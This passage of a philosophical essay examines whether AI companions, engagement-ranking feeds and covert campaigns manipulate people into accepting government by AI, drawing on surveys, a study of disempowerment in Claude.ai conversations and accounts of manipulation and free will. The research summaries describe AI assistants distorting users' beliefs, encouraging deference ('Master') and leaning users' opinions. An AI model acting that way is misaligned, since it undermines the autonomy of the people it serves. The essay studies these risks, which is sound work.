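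*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of the 1,099 Americans in the institute's 2024 survey wave thought sentient AI already existed. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) puts the figure for 2023 at 19%. So there was no visible rise in this belief over a year in which chatbots spread quickly. That doesn't contradict the trial by Kirk and colleagues, since few people talked daily with a warm chatbot in 2024, and an effect on a small minority would barely change a national average. But it is evidence against the idea that having AI in the background of their lives is enough to make people think it is conscious.

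Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Moral concern for AI also rose between 2021 and 2023. The two are compatible, since someone who thinks a machine might suffer has a good reason not to want it made. But when the institute put the same questions to another sample, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, only 57% supported the ban. Pauketat and her colleagues ask readers to treat the trends with caution.

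No study here tests whether moral concern for AI makes people more willing to accept succession, and it could just as well make them less willing. Kulveit's account gives one reason to expect acceptance. If AI systems are conscious, it becomes harder to dismiss the claim that preferring humans is a kind of racism, or the idea that AIs are our children. But someone who believes AI can suffer might also think that making it run the tax system forever is a kind of forced labour. Others may grant AI rights and still refuse to be governed by it, just as most people accept that foreigners have rights but don't want to be governed by them.

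The surveys cannot show whether anybody deliberately caused the rise in moral concern, but deliberate persuasion can have this effect. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* cites an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which a short conversation with a chatbot, prompted to persuade people that harming digital humans is as bad as harming ordinary ones, significantly increased participants' moral concern. Anyone who later finds that companion users care more about AI will have to rule out such persuasion before calling the change unplanned.

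### Letting a chatbot decide

The bus driver might instead get used to asking his companion what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service for its Claude models. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

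Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her, without her noticing, into ranking the economy above the forest, against her own values. Or she might value the forest but let the AI draft a public comment that leaves this out.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, mild meant that someone occasionally asked for the AI's opinion, and moderate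 meant that they regularly used it to settle right and wrong. Severe meant that they systematically handed over moral judgement to the AI, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

The model also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: attachment, dependence, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" passes whether the human chose mild, moderate or severe.

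Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and for actions were each between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. The researchers note that at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

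Rates also depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had actually happened. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that someone had adopted a false belief with the AI's help, and in 0.018% that someone had acted against their own values, usually by sending a message the AI had drafted, which they later regretted. They found no case in which someone's value judgement had demonstrably changed. They expect the true rates to be higher, because people who regret something may not come back and tell the chatbot.

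Emotional attachment to the AI was more common than deference to it as an authority. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, in which people mostly treated the AI as a therapist or romantic partner, but only 539 in which people seemed to treat it as an authority. In the second group, people most often treated the AI as an expert or mentor, though some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The classifier also flagged people who demanded that the AI call them "Master". These conversations were with Claude, which is not a companion product, so the balance may differ on companion apps.

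The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people had acted against their values got a much lower share, presumably because those users noticed and regretted it. A company that trained on these ratings would reward changes that people don't notice and discourage those they regret.

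It is less clear that training passes this reward on. Developers often guide training with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw a model into taking over someone's judgement, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model pick the best. The picked replies were about as disempowering as the rest. Disempowerment potential did become more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New models may have contributed, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. On this evidence, deference on Claude could be a selected effect or a by-product. The researchers looked only at single conversations, so they could not observe how long deference lasted.

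For the same reason, the bus driver would probably never appear in their figures. He doesn't ask his companion who should govern the country, and he never accepts a moral verdict on its word. Even if his values shift over five years of pleasant talk, each transcript looks harmless. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) similarly argues that seemingly insignificant conversations with therapy chatbots can add up to real influence over months or years. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to a machine helps, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen their trust.

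People who defer strongly to AI in private life may not do so in politics. A woman who lets a chatbot write her messages to her ex-husband may still be outraged at the thought of it setting her taxes. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed don't show whether private deference carries over, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues reports results on attachment, reliance and beliefs about consciousness, but none on AI rule. The closest measure of attitudes to succession is the Blue Rose poll that Teslo describes, but it was run only once. To find out whether companions change the answers, researchers would have to give companions to some people at random, then ask everyone in the study the same questions repeatedly over several years.

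### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

Many people write with an AI that suggests the next words, and its suggestions may favor one side of an issue. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people online to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people independently judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both the opinions that participants expressed in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

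This early experiment dates from when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and the researchers chose which way the suggestions leaned. They surveyed participants right after the writing, so the result doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted. There are at least two possible explanations: the suggestions may have raised points that the writers had not considered, or people may have come to agree with what they found themselves writing. The difference matters a lot for autonomy, because someone who meets a new argument can weigh it, whereas someone who infers her opinion from sentences she wrote half-automatically has weighed very little.

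A writing assistant can pick up a lean from its training text without anyone choosing it, and neither the company nor the user may notice. A district councillor who lets an assistant finish her article about AI in public services might become a little keener on the idea. People pay for the assistant because it saves them time, and if they would pay as much for one that leaned the other way, the change in their opinions is a by-product. But if the company trains the next version on the suggestions that people accept, the assistant will drift towards whatever its users find pleasant to write, and its effect on their opinions will be partly a result of selection.

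### How AI text comes back through training data

Her article then goes online, where other people read it and companies collect text to train new models, so a lean in one model can reach the next. Guilbeault and colleagues distinguish between AI as a mirror of culture, because a model records patterns in what people have written, and AI as an engine of culture, because the same model writes new text that people read. When that text goes back into training data, later models also record patterns that earlier models produced, as happened when the Sydney character spread to later models through their training data.

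A simple model shows when the loop would matter. Let $p_n$ be the share of text about government by AI that favours it, in the training data of the $n$-th model. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of new text comes from AI, that each model writes slightly more favourably than the text it learned from, by an amount $b$, and that human writers keep favouring AI government at a constant rate $h$. Then

$$p_{n+1}=(1-f)\,h+f\,(p_n+b)$$

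and the share settles at

$$p^{*}=h+\frac{f\,b}{1-f}$$

With $h$ at 10% and $b$ at two percentage points, the share settles at 12% if half of new text comes from AI, and at 28% if nine tenths does. It settles because human writers' views stay fixed. But the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that their views may shift. If writers' views follow what they read, we can replace $h$ with $p_n$, and the share grows by $fb$ with each model generation and never settles. When half of new text comes from AI, the share grows by one percentage point per generation, so going from 10% to 60% would take fifty generations. At nine tenths, it would take about 28.

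The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the old text that companies keep using, the filters they apply to new text and the chance that the lean is against AI rule. Still, it suggests that the loop is slow by itself, and that its strength depends more on whether people keep their own views than on how much text AI writes. Guilbeault and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that such feedback is important, but nobody cited here has measured it for opinions about AI.

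Part of the loop is deliberate. As Sharma and colleagues note, companies now also train models on text that other models generated from a written description of how the AI should behave. If a company writes that an assistant should seem content to serve, it has steered how the assistant talks about itself, perhaps without considering what the bus driver will conclude about AI government.

Guilbeault and colleagues argue, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, that the more precisely AI tools can describe a culture, the worse they become at predicting where it will go, because the same systems are now influencing that culture. It is similarly difficult to learn what people would have thought without AI, because people it has not affected are getting hard to find. In the year before the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction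 or emotional support, most of them through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

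## Whether manipulation needs someone who intends it

Suppose a long randomised trial showed that AI companions had led many people to accept a handover to AI. Opponents of the handover would say the companions had manipulated these people. The makers would reply that they had only tried to sell companionship and help. The two sides could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was manipulation, because philosophers have not settled whether manipulation needs someone who intends it.

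The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, starts from everyday tactics such as charm, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on yours. These tactics are neither rational persuasion nor coercion. (In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means something more drastic, the wholesale reprogramming of a mind.)

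One case in the entry suggests why intent might matter. Jones is on his way to a job interview on a crowded underground train, and he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Passengers on the train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse him. If the train had lurched and Jones had knocked the rival out by accident, he would have done him no wrong, although the rival would still have missed the interview. Noggle uses the case against a common defence of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better), which is that every choice has to be presented in some way. The case also fits the imaginary country, where the covert campaign and the companions may leave voters with the same opinions, but only the campaign involves someone who, like Jones, acts deliberately to bring about the result.

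### Accounts that require an aim

Much of the recent debate starts from a 1996 paper by Noggle, who compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, a belief is true and relevant to the matter at hand, a desire fits what the person thinks she has reason to do, and an emotion draws her attention to what is important. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) gives Noggle's definition as follows. Someone manipulates another person if and only if he intentionally influences her attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what he considers ideal for her. The standard is therefore the manipulator's own, just as lying depends on what the speaker himself believes to be false.

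On this account, the covert campaign is manipulation even if the company sincerely believes that AI rule would be a blessing, because the company makes voters think that ordinary citizens run the fake accounts and knows that this is false. The feed's software has no ideals for voters, so it can't lead them away from any.

On Noggle's definition, an influencer manipulates people only if he moves them away from what he considers ideal for them. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate if he honestly thinks the fear appropriate. Werner finds such results hard to believe and offers more extreme cases. In one, a school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks it ideal for her to feel afraid and inferior. In another, Egon thinks that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests, so he could deceive them and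 play on their emotions without manipulating anyone. Werner concludes that the account cannot give plausible, definite verdicts without considering whether the influencer's ideals are good. The same problem arises for a company that sincerely believes in its cause. If it dropped the fake accounts, admitted its payments and filled the cinemas with sentimental films, voters might end up with the feelings it thought they should have, and its influence would not count as manipulation under Noggle's definition.

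Massimo Renzo's definition, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids this by looking at the target's reasons. A manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses her reasoning rather than disabling it. Suppose a voter sees hundreds of apparently ordinary people come to support the handover and takes this as some evidence in its favour. She is reasoning sensibly, and the company behind the fake accounts relies on this. Renzo thinks the wrong lies in using a person's own powers of choice for someone else's ends. The feed may also exploit sensible reasoning, and the platform earns money when it does, but nobody has intentionally used the voters' reasoning this way.

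Marcia Baron sets a weaker condition, on which a manipulator need not want to mislead anyone. He need only aim to get the other person to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, and he may be unaware of the aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan manipulates, but most of us have met people who behave as she does.

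Many philosophers accept something close to Baron's view. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson describe the usual account in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University essay summarising a longer chapter. On this account, manipulation combines a conscious or unconscious intention to get someone to do something with too little concern for that person as an agent.

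The video platform comes close to fitting this recipe. Its engineers aim to keep people watching and aren't particular about how, so they may well have manipulated the nurse into her third hour of clips. But they had no aim concerning her views on government, so they did not manipulate her into accepting the handover. Suppose a swindler courts a widow for her savings, takes her to the opera and leaves her with a lifelong love of Verdi. He manipulated her out of her money, but it would be strange to say he manipulated her into loving Verdi. Likewise, the maker of the bus driver's companion might make it clingy to keep him paying, but that would not mean the maker had manipulated him into voting for the handover. So whether someone has manipulated a person depends on which change in that person we mean.

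If manipulation can involve unconscious aims, as Manne argues, slightly more cases count. An engineer who privately longs for AI rule might keep finding technical reasons to prefer whichever ranking favours the soothing clips. He would be like Joan, and the country's drift would no longer be clearly unsteered, though searching his emails would not reveal his longing.

### Accounts that look at the influence itself

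Other definitions focus on how the influence works. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The nurse's feed fits that description well, but it falls outside their definition because they also require that someone intends the influence. It's doubtful, though, that manipulation has to be hidden. Nagging and guilt trips are usually open, and Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation isn't always hidden.

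Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition of manipulation does not mention intent. On her account, manipulating someone means directly influencing their beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of the relevant ideals, in ways that are typically or probably not in the person's interest. Read literally, this could cover both the feed and the companions. If the bus driver trusts AI with the country's taxes because it handled his parking fine well, his belief falls short, because one parking fine is weak evidence about taxes. The condition about interest is harder to apply, because part of the voters' dispute is whether the handover would be good for him.

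Allen Wood goes further and allows for manipulation without a manipulator, citing the market and advertising. Suppose one advertiser wants to sell shampoo and another wants to sell cars. Decades of such advertisements may lead people in general to measure their lives by what they own, even though none of the advertisers wants that. Wood also argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence. He wants the word to describe facts about a situation, which can then be reasons to condemn it.

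But if manipulation doesn't need someone who intends it, far too much seems to count as manipulation. Pepp and her colleagues give the case of Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who closely resembles his former partner, and he feels a sudden, strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires without engaging his judgment, and the change is bad for him, but she has not manipulated him. Things without minds can do the same. Suppose Jane is walking to the polling station, mistakes a streak of mud on the path for a snake, turns back in fright and doesn't vote. Her fear falls short of any ideal for fear, and it kept her from doing something she cared about, but nobody would say the mud manipulated her.

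### When the effect helps explain the cause

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson propose a way to rule out the cases of Jane and Daniel without requiring that someone intend the manipulation. On their account, a feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and only if this tendency is part of why the feature or behaviour is there, which makes the influence a selected effect. The stranger looks the way she does for reasons that have nothing to do with Daniel, and the mud is on the path because it rained, so neither counts as manipulation.

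Their example is an Instagram engineer who builds software to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, judging interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the software shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others feel repelled but can't stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this. The software shows these videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. So the software manipulates viewers, although nobody is trying to manipulate them.

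The feed in the imaginary country can meet the same condition, with the change of opinion as the relevant effect. Software trained to maximise viewing over a year selects the clip about the well-run town over the one about the cat only because some viewers become converts, so the conversions help explain why the nurse sees the clip. If software trained only to maximise the next click happened to show her the clip and she changed her mind, the change would not help explain the choice, and the condition would not hold.

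So the same clip could change the same nurse in the same way and count as manipulation on one platform but not on another. Accounts that require an aim have the same feature, odd as it may sound, since a cynical friend can manipulate her with the same words a sincere friend uses to advise her. Real feeds may not meet the condition for political attitudes. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party without measurably raising engagement, so there was no visible sign that the ranking would favour those posts because of that change.

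The companions don't meet the explanatory condition, because the case stipulates that their effect on opinion is a by-product. The bus driver's change of mind doesn't help explain why companions exist or why they talk as they do. In this respect his companion is like Daniel's stranger, except that he talks to it every evening. The verdict could change if a company noticed the drift and kept its companions as they were partly because it liked where customers' opinions were heading, since the drift would then help explain why they are that way. If the company noticed but didn't care, the condition would still not be met, though the company might deserve blame for its indifference.

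The first of the proposal's two weak points is the idea of bypassing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if bypassing means cutting reasoning out altogether, it covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages as people imagine them, but if it means any non-rational influence, it includes dressing up for a job interview. The soothing clips lie somewhere in between, because the nurse could have asked whether the town in the film was typical, but the film made it pleasant not to ask.

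The second weak point is that some harmless things meet the condition. A catchy tune spreads because it sticks in people's heads, but it seems silly to say that it manipulates them. Pepp and her colleagues could accept that it does, or they could require more bypassing than a tune involves. Otherwise, the example suggests that our everyday idea of manipulation still involves an agent somewhere.

Someone who calls a feed manipulative could be making one of three kinds of claim. A conceptual claim is that the word as we already use it covers machines. A practical claim is that calling the software a manipulator is useful, whatever the word strictly means, for instance because it lets a regulator act without first finding a guilty engineer. A revisionary claim is that the existing concept requires someone who intends the manipulation, and that we should replace it with one that doesn't. Pepp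 and her colleagues seem to want more than a useful way of talking, since they say the algorithm itself is rightly called the manipulator. But their reasons for working out an intention-free concept are largely practical. They think people's autonomy and well-being online are at stake and that we need to know where responsibility lies, and they want companies to take suitable precautions before releasing such software.

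Most people's conviction that manipulation spoils an agreement comes from cases involving swindlers and bullies. If the revised concept of manipulation also covers software, such as a feed, that influences people's politics without anyone intending it, an opponent of the handover who relies on that concept can't assume the conviction applies to the new cases. She needs a separate argument that what is bad about swindling is also present in the feed's influence.

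### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that theories of manipulation have focused on what manipulators intend, when they should focus on what manipulators fail to care about. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that Noggle's definition misses clear cases. In one, a politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins, although she doesn't care about it herself. She doesn't want voters to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. Klenk thinks she has still manipulated them, because she would have used any other method that worked better.

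His central test for telling persuasion from manipulation is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not shown the other person her reasons. A manipulator would not have. The influencer need not care about the other person's goals in general. A marketer who puts up a poster with the real benefits of a new medicine passes, even if she has no interest in its readers' lives.

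In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) keeps the requirement that manipulation is no accident, but he argues that an influence can be purposeful because it has a function, even if nobody intended it. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any one person meant it to. YouTube's "watch next" software has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects videos without regard to whether they would show viewers a reason to watch. On this view, the software is manipulative whatever its designers had in mind.

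Pepp and her colleagues would also call many feeds manipulative, but their account differs from Klenk's over a feed that happens to convert people with good arguments. Suppose the most successful clip is a careful lecture on the case for the handover, and the viewers it convinces go on to watch ten more lectures. Their change of opinion explains the clip's success, but nothing has bypassed their judgment, so the explanatory condition alone doesn't make it manipulation. On Klenk's account it is still manipulation, because the software would have replaced the lecture with a kitten video if that had done better.

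The same test can count open argument as manipulation. Some advocates of the handover will have chosen their arguments from focus groups and would replace them with a jingle if it polled better. By this test, they would be manipulating voters even if their arguments were sound. This seems right about the advocates, but we learn little from it about the voters, who heard sound arguments and weighed them. Klenk doesn't think that calling an influence manipulative settles whether it is wrong. On his account, lovers, parents and joking friends manipulate each other, often harmlessly. He also admits that it is difficult to keep the account from counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

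The companions may well choose warm words because people like hearing them and come back for more, which would make the companions manipulative in getting people to return. But changing the bus driver's view of government is not one of their functions, so his companion doesn't manipulate him on that subject.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, which he defines as behaviour that an injustice explains. On that view, a person's behaviour can be manipulated even if nobody behaved manipulatively. Whether this applies to the bus driver depends on facts outside the conversations. If he turned to a companion because the council unjustly closed the only day centre in the area, and the companion changed his vote, an injustice would have contributed to his vote, but it might not explain the vote in the way the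 definition requires. A rich and sociable man who had the same conversations would presumably not count as manipulated.

### Four ways an AI system can resemble a manipulator

Engineers and auditors need a way to measure manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of it differ: whether an AI system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, how unaware people are of the change, and whether the change harms them. They do not choose among these definitions.

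To find an incentive, one can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's choices to whatever they affect, and from there to its reward. The system has an incentive to change something if a path from its choices to its reward runs through that thing. For the nurse's feed, one path runs from the clip to her opinion, then to her viewing time, and then to the reward. For the bus driver's companion, the path runs through his fondness for it, and no path runs from his opinion about government to the reward. The incentive test separates the feed from the companions, as the explanatory condition does. But the two tests differ, because an incentive can exist even if the software never acts on it, whereas the explanatory condition concerns why something actually happened.

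Carroll and his colleagues report several proposals for measuring intent, and the feed meets only some of them. One is to check whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The feed seems to pass, because engineers retrain it every week, and if viewers became immune to soothing clips it would soon show them something else. Another proposal requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result, and an ordinary ranking program foresees nothing about the nurse's politics.

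Leaving intent out brings back a version of the mud problem. A system that tries things at random might do something covert, harmful and well rewarded once and never again. Calling that manipulation would be odd, since it was an accident.

Carroll and his colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They say someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows about it but doesn't agree is being coerced. Neither category fits a teenager who openly nags his parents for a phone. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system has changed them may prompt them to say yes.

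Defining manipulation by harm again requires choosing a reference course, because we can't say the feed harmed the nurse without knowing what she would otherwise have become. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence on people as manipulation, but that would include a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning, since its purpose is to change what pupils believe.

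### The verdicts on the four routes

The table shows what each account implies about the voters' change of opinion on the handover, leaving aside how long they watched or what they paid. It lists which of the four axes are present but omits harm, which the voters dispute on every route.

| Account | Open argument | Covert campaign | Engagement ranking | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996): leads people away from the influencer's own ideals for them | No, if advocates are sincere | Yes | No | No |
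| Renzo: intentional interference with people's response to their reasons | No | Yes | No | No |
| Baron and Manne: an aim, conscious or not, pursued recklessly | No, unless advocates are reckless | Yes | No, only into watching | No, at most into staying |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence on purpose | No | Yes | No, hidden but not on purpose | No, hidden but not on purpose |
| Barnhill: attitudes fall short of ideals, against people's interest | No | Yes, if against voters' interest | Yes, if both parts hold | Yes, if both parts hold |
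| Wood: possible without a manipulator | No | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Pepp and colleagues: bypasses judgment and occurs partly for that reason | No | Yes | Yes, if the clips bypass judgment | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Only by advocates who would use anything that worked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour that an injustice explains | No | Yes, if the deception is an injustice | Depends on the platform | Depends on why people use them |
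| The four axes | Incentive, intent | Incentive, intent, covertness | Incentive, covertness | Covertness |

The accounts agree closely about the covert campaign and mostly agree about open argument, but they disagree about the last two columns, the feed and the companions. The accounts in the first four rows treat these two cases alike, because neither involves anyone trying to change opinions about the handover. The explanatory condition, the indifference view and the incentive axis distinguish them. Someone who believes that the feed manipulated the country but the companions didn't is assuming, perhaps without knowing it, that manipulation requires the effect to be there for a reason.

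The injustice row and Wood's row are the least definite because they depend on facts about society that the four routes don't specify. Barnhill's definition would also apply to the companions, but it must first exclude the case of Jane's mud. The obvious way to do that is with the explanatory condition, which excludes the companions too.

### Asking what is objectionable instead

Barnhill has since suggested that applied ethics can often do without a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her advice in 2022 was to find the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation, then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Cohen supports this advice in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, where he argues that no feature that makes an act wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy,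 is present in every case of manipulation. If so, someone who shows that the feed manipulates still has to show what is wrong with it.

The covert campaign was objectionable because the company lied about who was speaking and hid its payments. The lie did its damage by giving voters false evidence about what their fellow citizens thought. If a software fault had published thousands of test messages as the views of ordinary people, the voters would have had the same false evidence, but nobody would have insulted them. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as causal levers, and only someone who wants a result can treat a reason like that. So intent still matters under this advice, because some objectionable features exist only when someone intends something.

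The nurse's feed shows her many towns that AI runs well and few that it runs badly, and she cannot tell how biased this sample is. A fire that destroyed one side's books in the town library would be unfair to its readers in much the same way. *Online manipulation* (2022), a chapter in a book that Klenk edited with Fleur Jongepier, lists five factors that can make online manipulation more effective, harder to resist or worse in its effects. They are personalisation, opacity, flow (the way one thing leads smoothly to the next), lack of user control and the organisation's moral compass. Only the last is about people's motives, and the other four can be present in a feed whatever its engineers want. Barnhill's advice therefore works well for the feed, and it makes the dispute over the word "manipulation" less urgent.

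It works less well for the companions. The bus driver's companion hasn't lied to him about government and may never have mentioned it. His evidence is a little lopsided, since he has only seen AI be kind to him and has never seen it refuse anyone a pension. He doesn't know that the conversations are changing him, but the woman who stopped minding the rain didn't know what was happening to her either. Still, his view of government came from something that had very little to do with it.

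That could be the objectionable feature, but it is common. People take their politics from parents, neighbours and workmates whom they happen to like, and hardly anyone proposes to disqualify them. In a comment on a book by George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, the economic writer Sarah Skwire says she thinks they are too quick to see manipulation wherever poorer people choose differently from how they would. Someone who dislikes the handover could make the same mistake about the bus driver. If there is something wrong with how he came to his view that isn't wrong with voting as one's father did, it may be that millions of companions built on a few models could all lean the same way, whereas fathers disagree with each other.

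## Whether removing the manipulator makes a changed mind freer

The dispute over the word "manipulation" is about the influencer, but the nurse and the bus driver might be equally free or unfree whatever changed their minds. Philosophers of free will test whether the manipulator matters by describing a person whom a manipulator has changed, then removing the manipulator from the story and keeping the change. If the person still seems unfree, the manipulator's presence can't be the whole explanation.

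### Sally and Natalie

The best-known victim of manipulation is Sally, from a thought experiment by Alfred Mele. She is one of the kindest people on earth, and a desire to do anyone serious harm could never take root in her. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, because her memory is intact, but it fits her new values, so she makes a plan and kills him that afternoon. Chuck has also killed a man, but when he was younger he freely set out to get rid of his misgivings about torturing animals. At the time of the killings, Sally and Chuck have much the same values and reason about equally well, yet many people who hear both stories blame Chuck and excuse Sally.

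Natalie is as kind as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm over her house changes her overnight, much as the psychologists changed Sally, and she too kills her neighbour. This is a natural-force case, in which an accident that no agent caused changes a person in the same way a manipulator would.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, distinguish two kinds of explanation for Sally's case. On manipulator-focused views, she is not fully responsible for the killing because she was subject to another agent's will. On bypassing views, she is not responsible because the psychologists changed her values without engaging her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain them. Both explanations fit Sally's case, so it can't show which is right, but they have different implications for Natalie's. On manipulator-focused views, Natalie has no such excuse,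 because a storm has no will, and many defenders of these views are happy to say that she is responsible. On bypassing views, she is excused for the same reason as Sally.

Bypassing views also face a hard case. Diana, a goddess who can foresee everything, creates a zygote so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his parents conceived him in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie for what he does. But Ernie had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she made him, and he reasons as well as Bernie, so only a manipulator-focused view can explain why he would be less responsible.

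Defenders of bypassing views also don't claim that all bypassing removes responsibility. In an example from Mele, Carl has vowed to give up snacks for six months. Once a day a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that make him want one, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl can resist the urge, and Mele finds it implausible that his responsibility depends on whether the urge came from the messages or from ordinary hunger. Anyone applying these views to a soothing clip would therefore need to consider the size and strength of the change it causes.

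### What a manipulator is supposed to add

Gideon Yaffe explains why it matters whether a person or misfortune shapes someone, even when the effect is the same. He compares two prisoners who grow up in dark rooms. A captor conditions the first to be docile so that he will never threaten a certain monarch. The second suffers the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. If the first prisoner began to turn rebellious, the captor would notice and correct him, whereas no one would correct the second, who would turn out differently. So the captor leaves his prisoner fewer possible lives than misfortune would.

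Yaffe's prisoners change slowly, as voters do. Suppose that public support for the handover fell in the third year. The company behind the covert campaign would pay for more films, but the companions would go on chatting as before. The feed is in between, because its software would look for more persuasive clips only if the drop in support reduced viewing time. In discussing a robotic tutor, Yaffe also suggests that something can keep a person on course in this way without intending anything. His view could therefore treat the feed as a threat to the nurse's freedom even though no one at the platform cares what she thinks of AI rule.

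De Marco and Cyr raise two difficulties for Yaffe. First, Sally's psychologists could die as soon as they finished the operation, and she would seem no freer. (One could reply that such skilled psychologists would already have allowed for anything that might go wrong.) The second difficulty comes from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist monitors Frank's brain, ready to force a certain choice if Frank is not going to make it himself, but Frank makes it for his own reasons and the neuroscientist does nothing. Frank seems responsible for the choice even though it was the only one open to him. Having fewer possible lives is therefore not enough to undermine responsibility, and Yaffe would have to add that the manipulator actually intervened.

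Robyn Repko Waller's proposal includes that condition. On her view, someone deserves less praise or blame for an act if another person effectively intends her to do it and brings it about by intervening, provided she did not arrange this herself. This description also fits a friend who gets you to eat a chocolate bar by suggesting it, though Waller accepts that such an influence might reduce responsibility only slightly. In the referendum, the advocates in the open argument intend people to vote yes and succeed by giving them reasons, while the makers of the companions do not intend this. Her condition therefore has the strange result that the voters who listened to a public debate would be slightly less responsible for their votes than the voters who drifted.

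De Marco and Cyr then tell new versions of Sally's story in which the manipulators' plans go astray:

- Another neighbour, Henry, sees Sally getting rid of George's body, so she kills him as well, which the psychologists neither foresaw nor intended.
- The psychologists go to the wrong address and operate on Sally instead of the woman they were after.
- A beginner at this kind of surgery turns a kind woman into a murderer by pure luck. Most of his later patients die, and one ends up obsessed with petting penguins.
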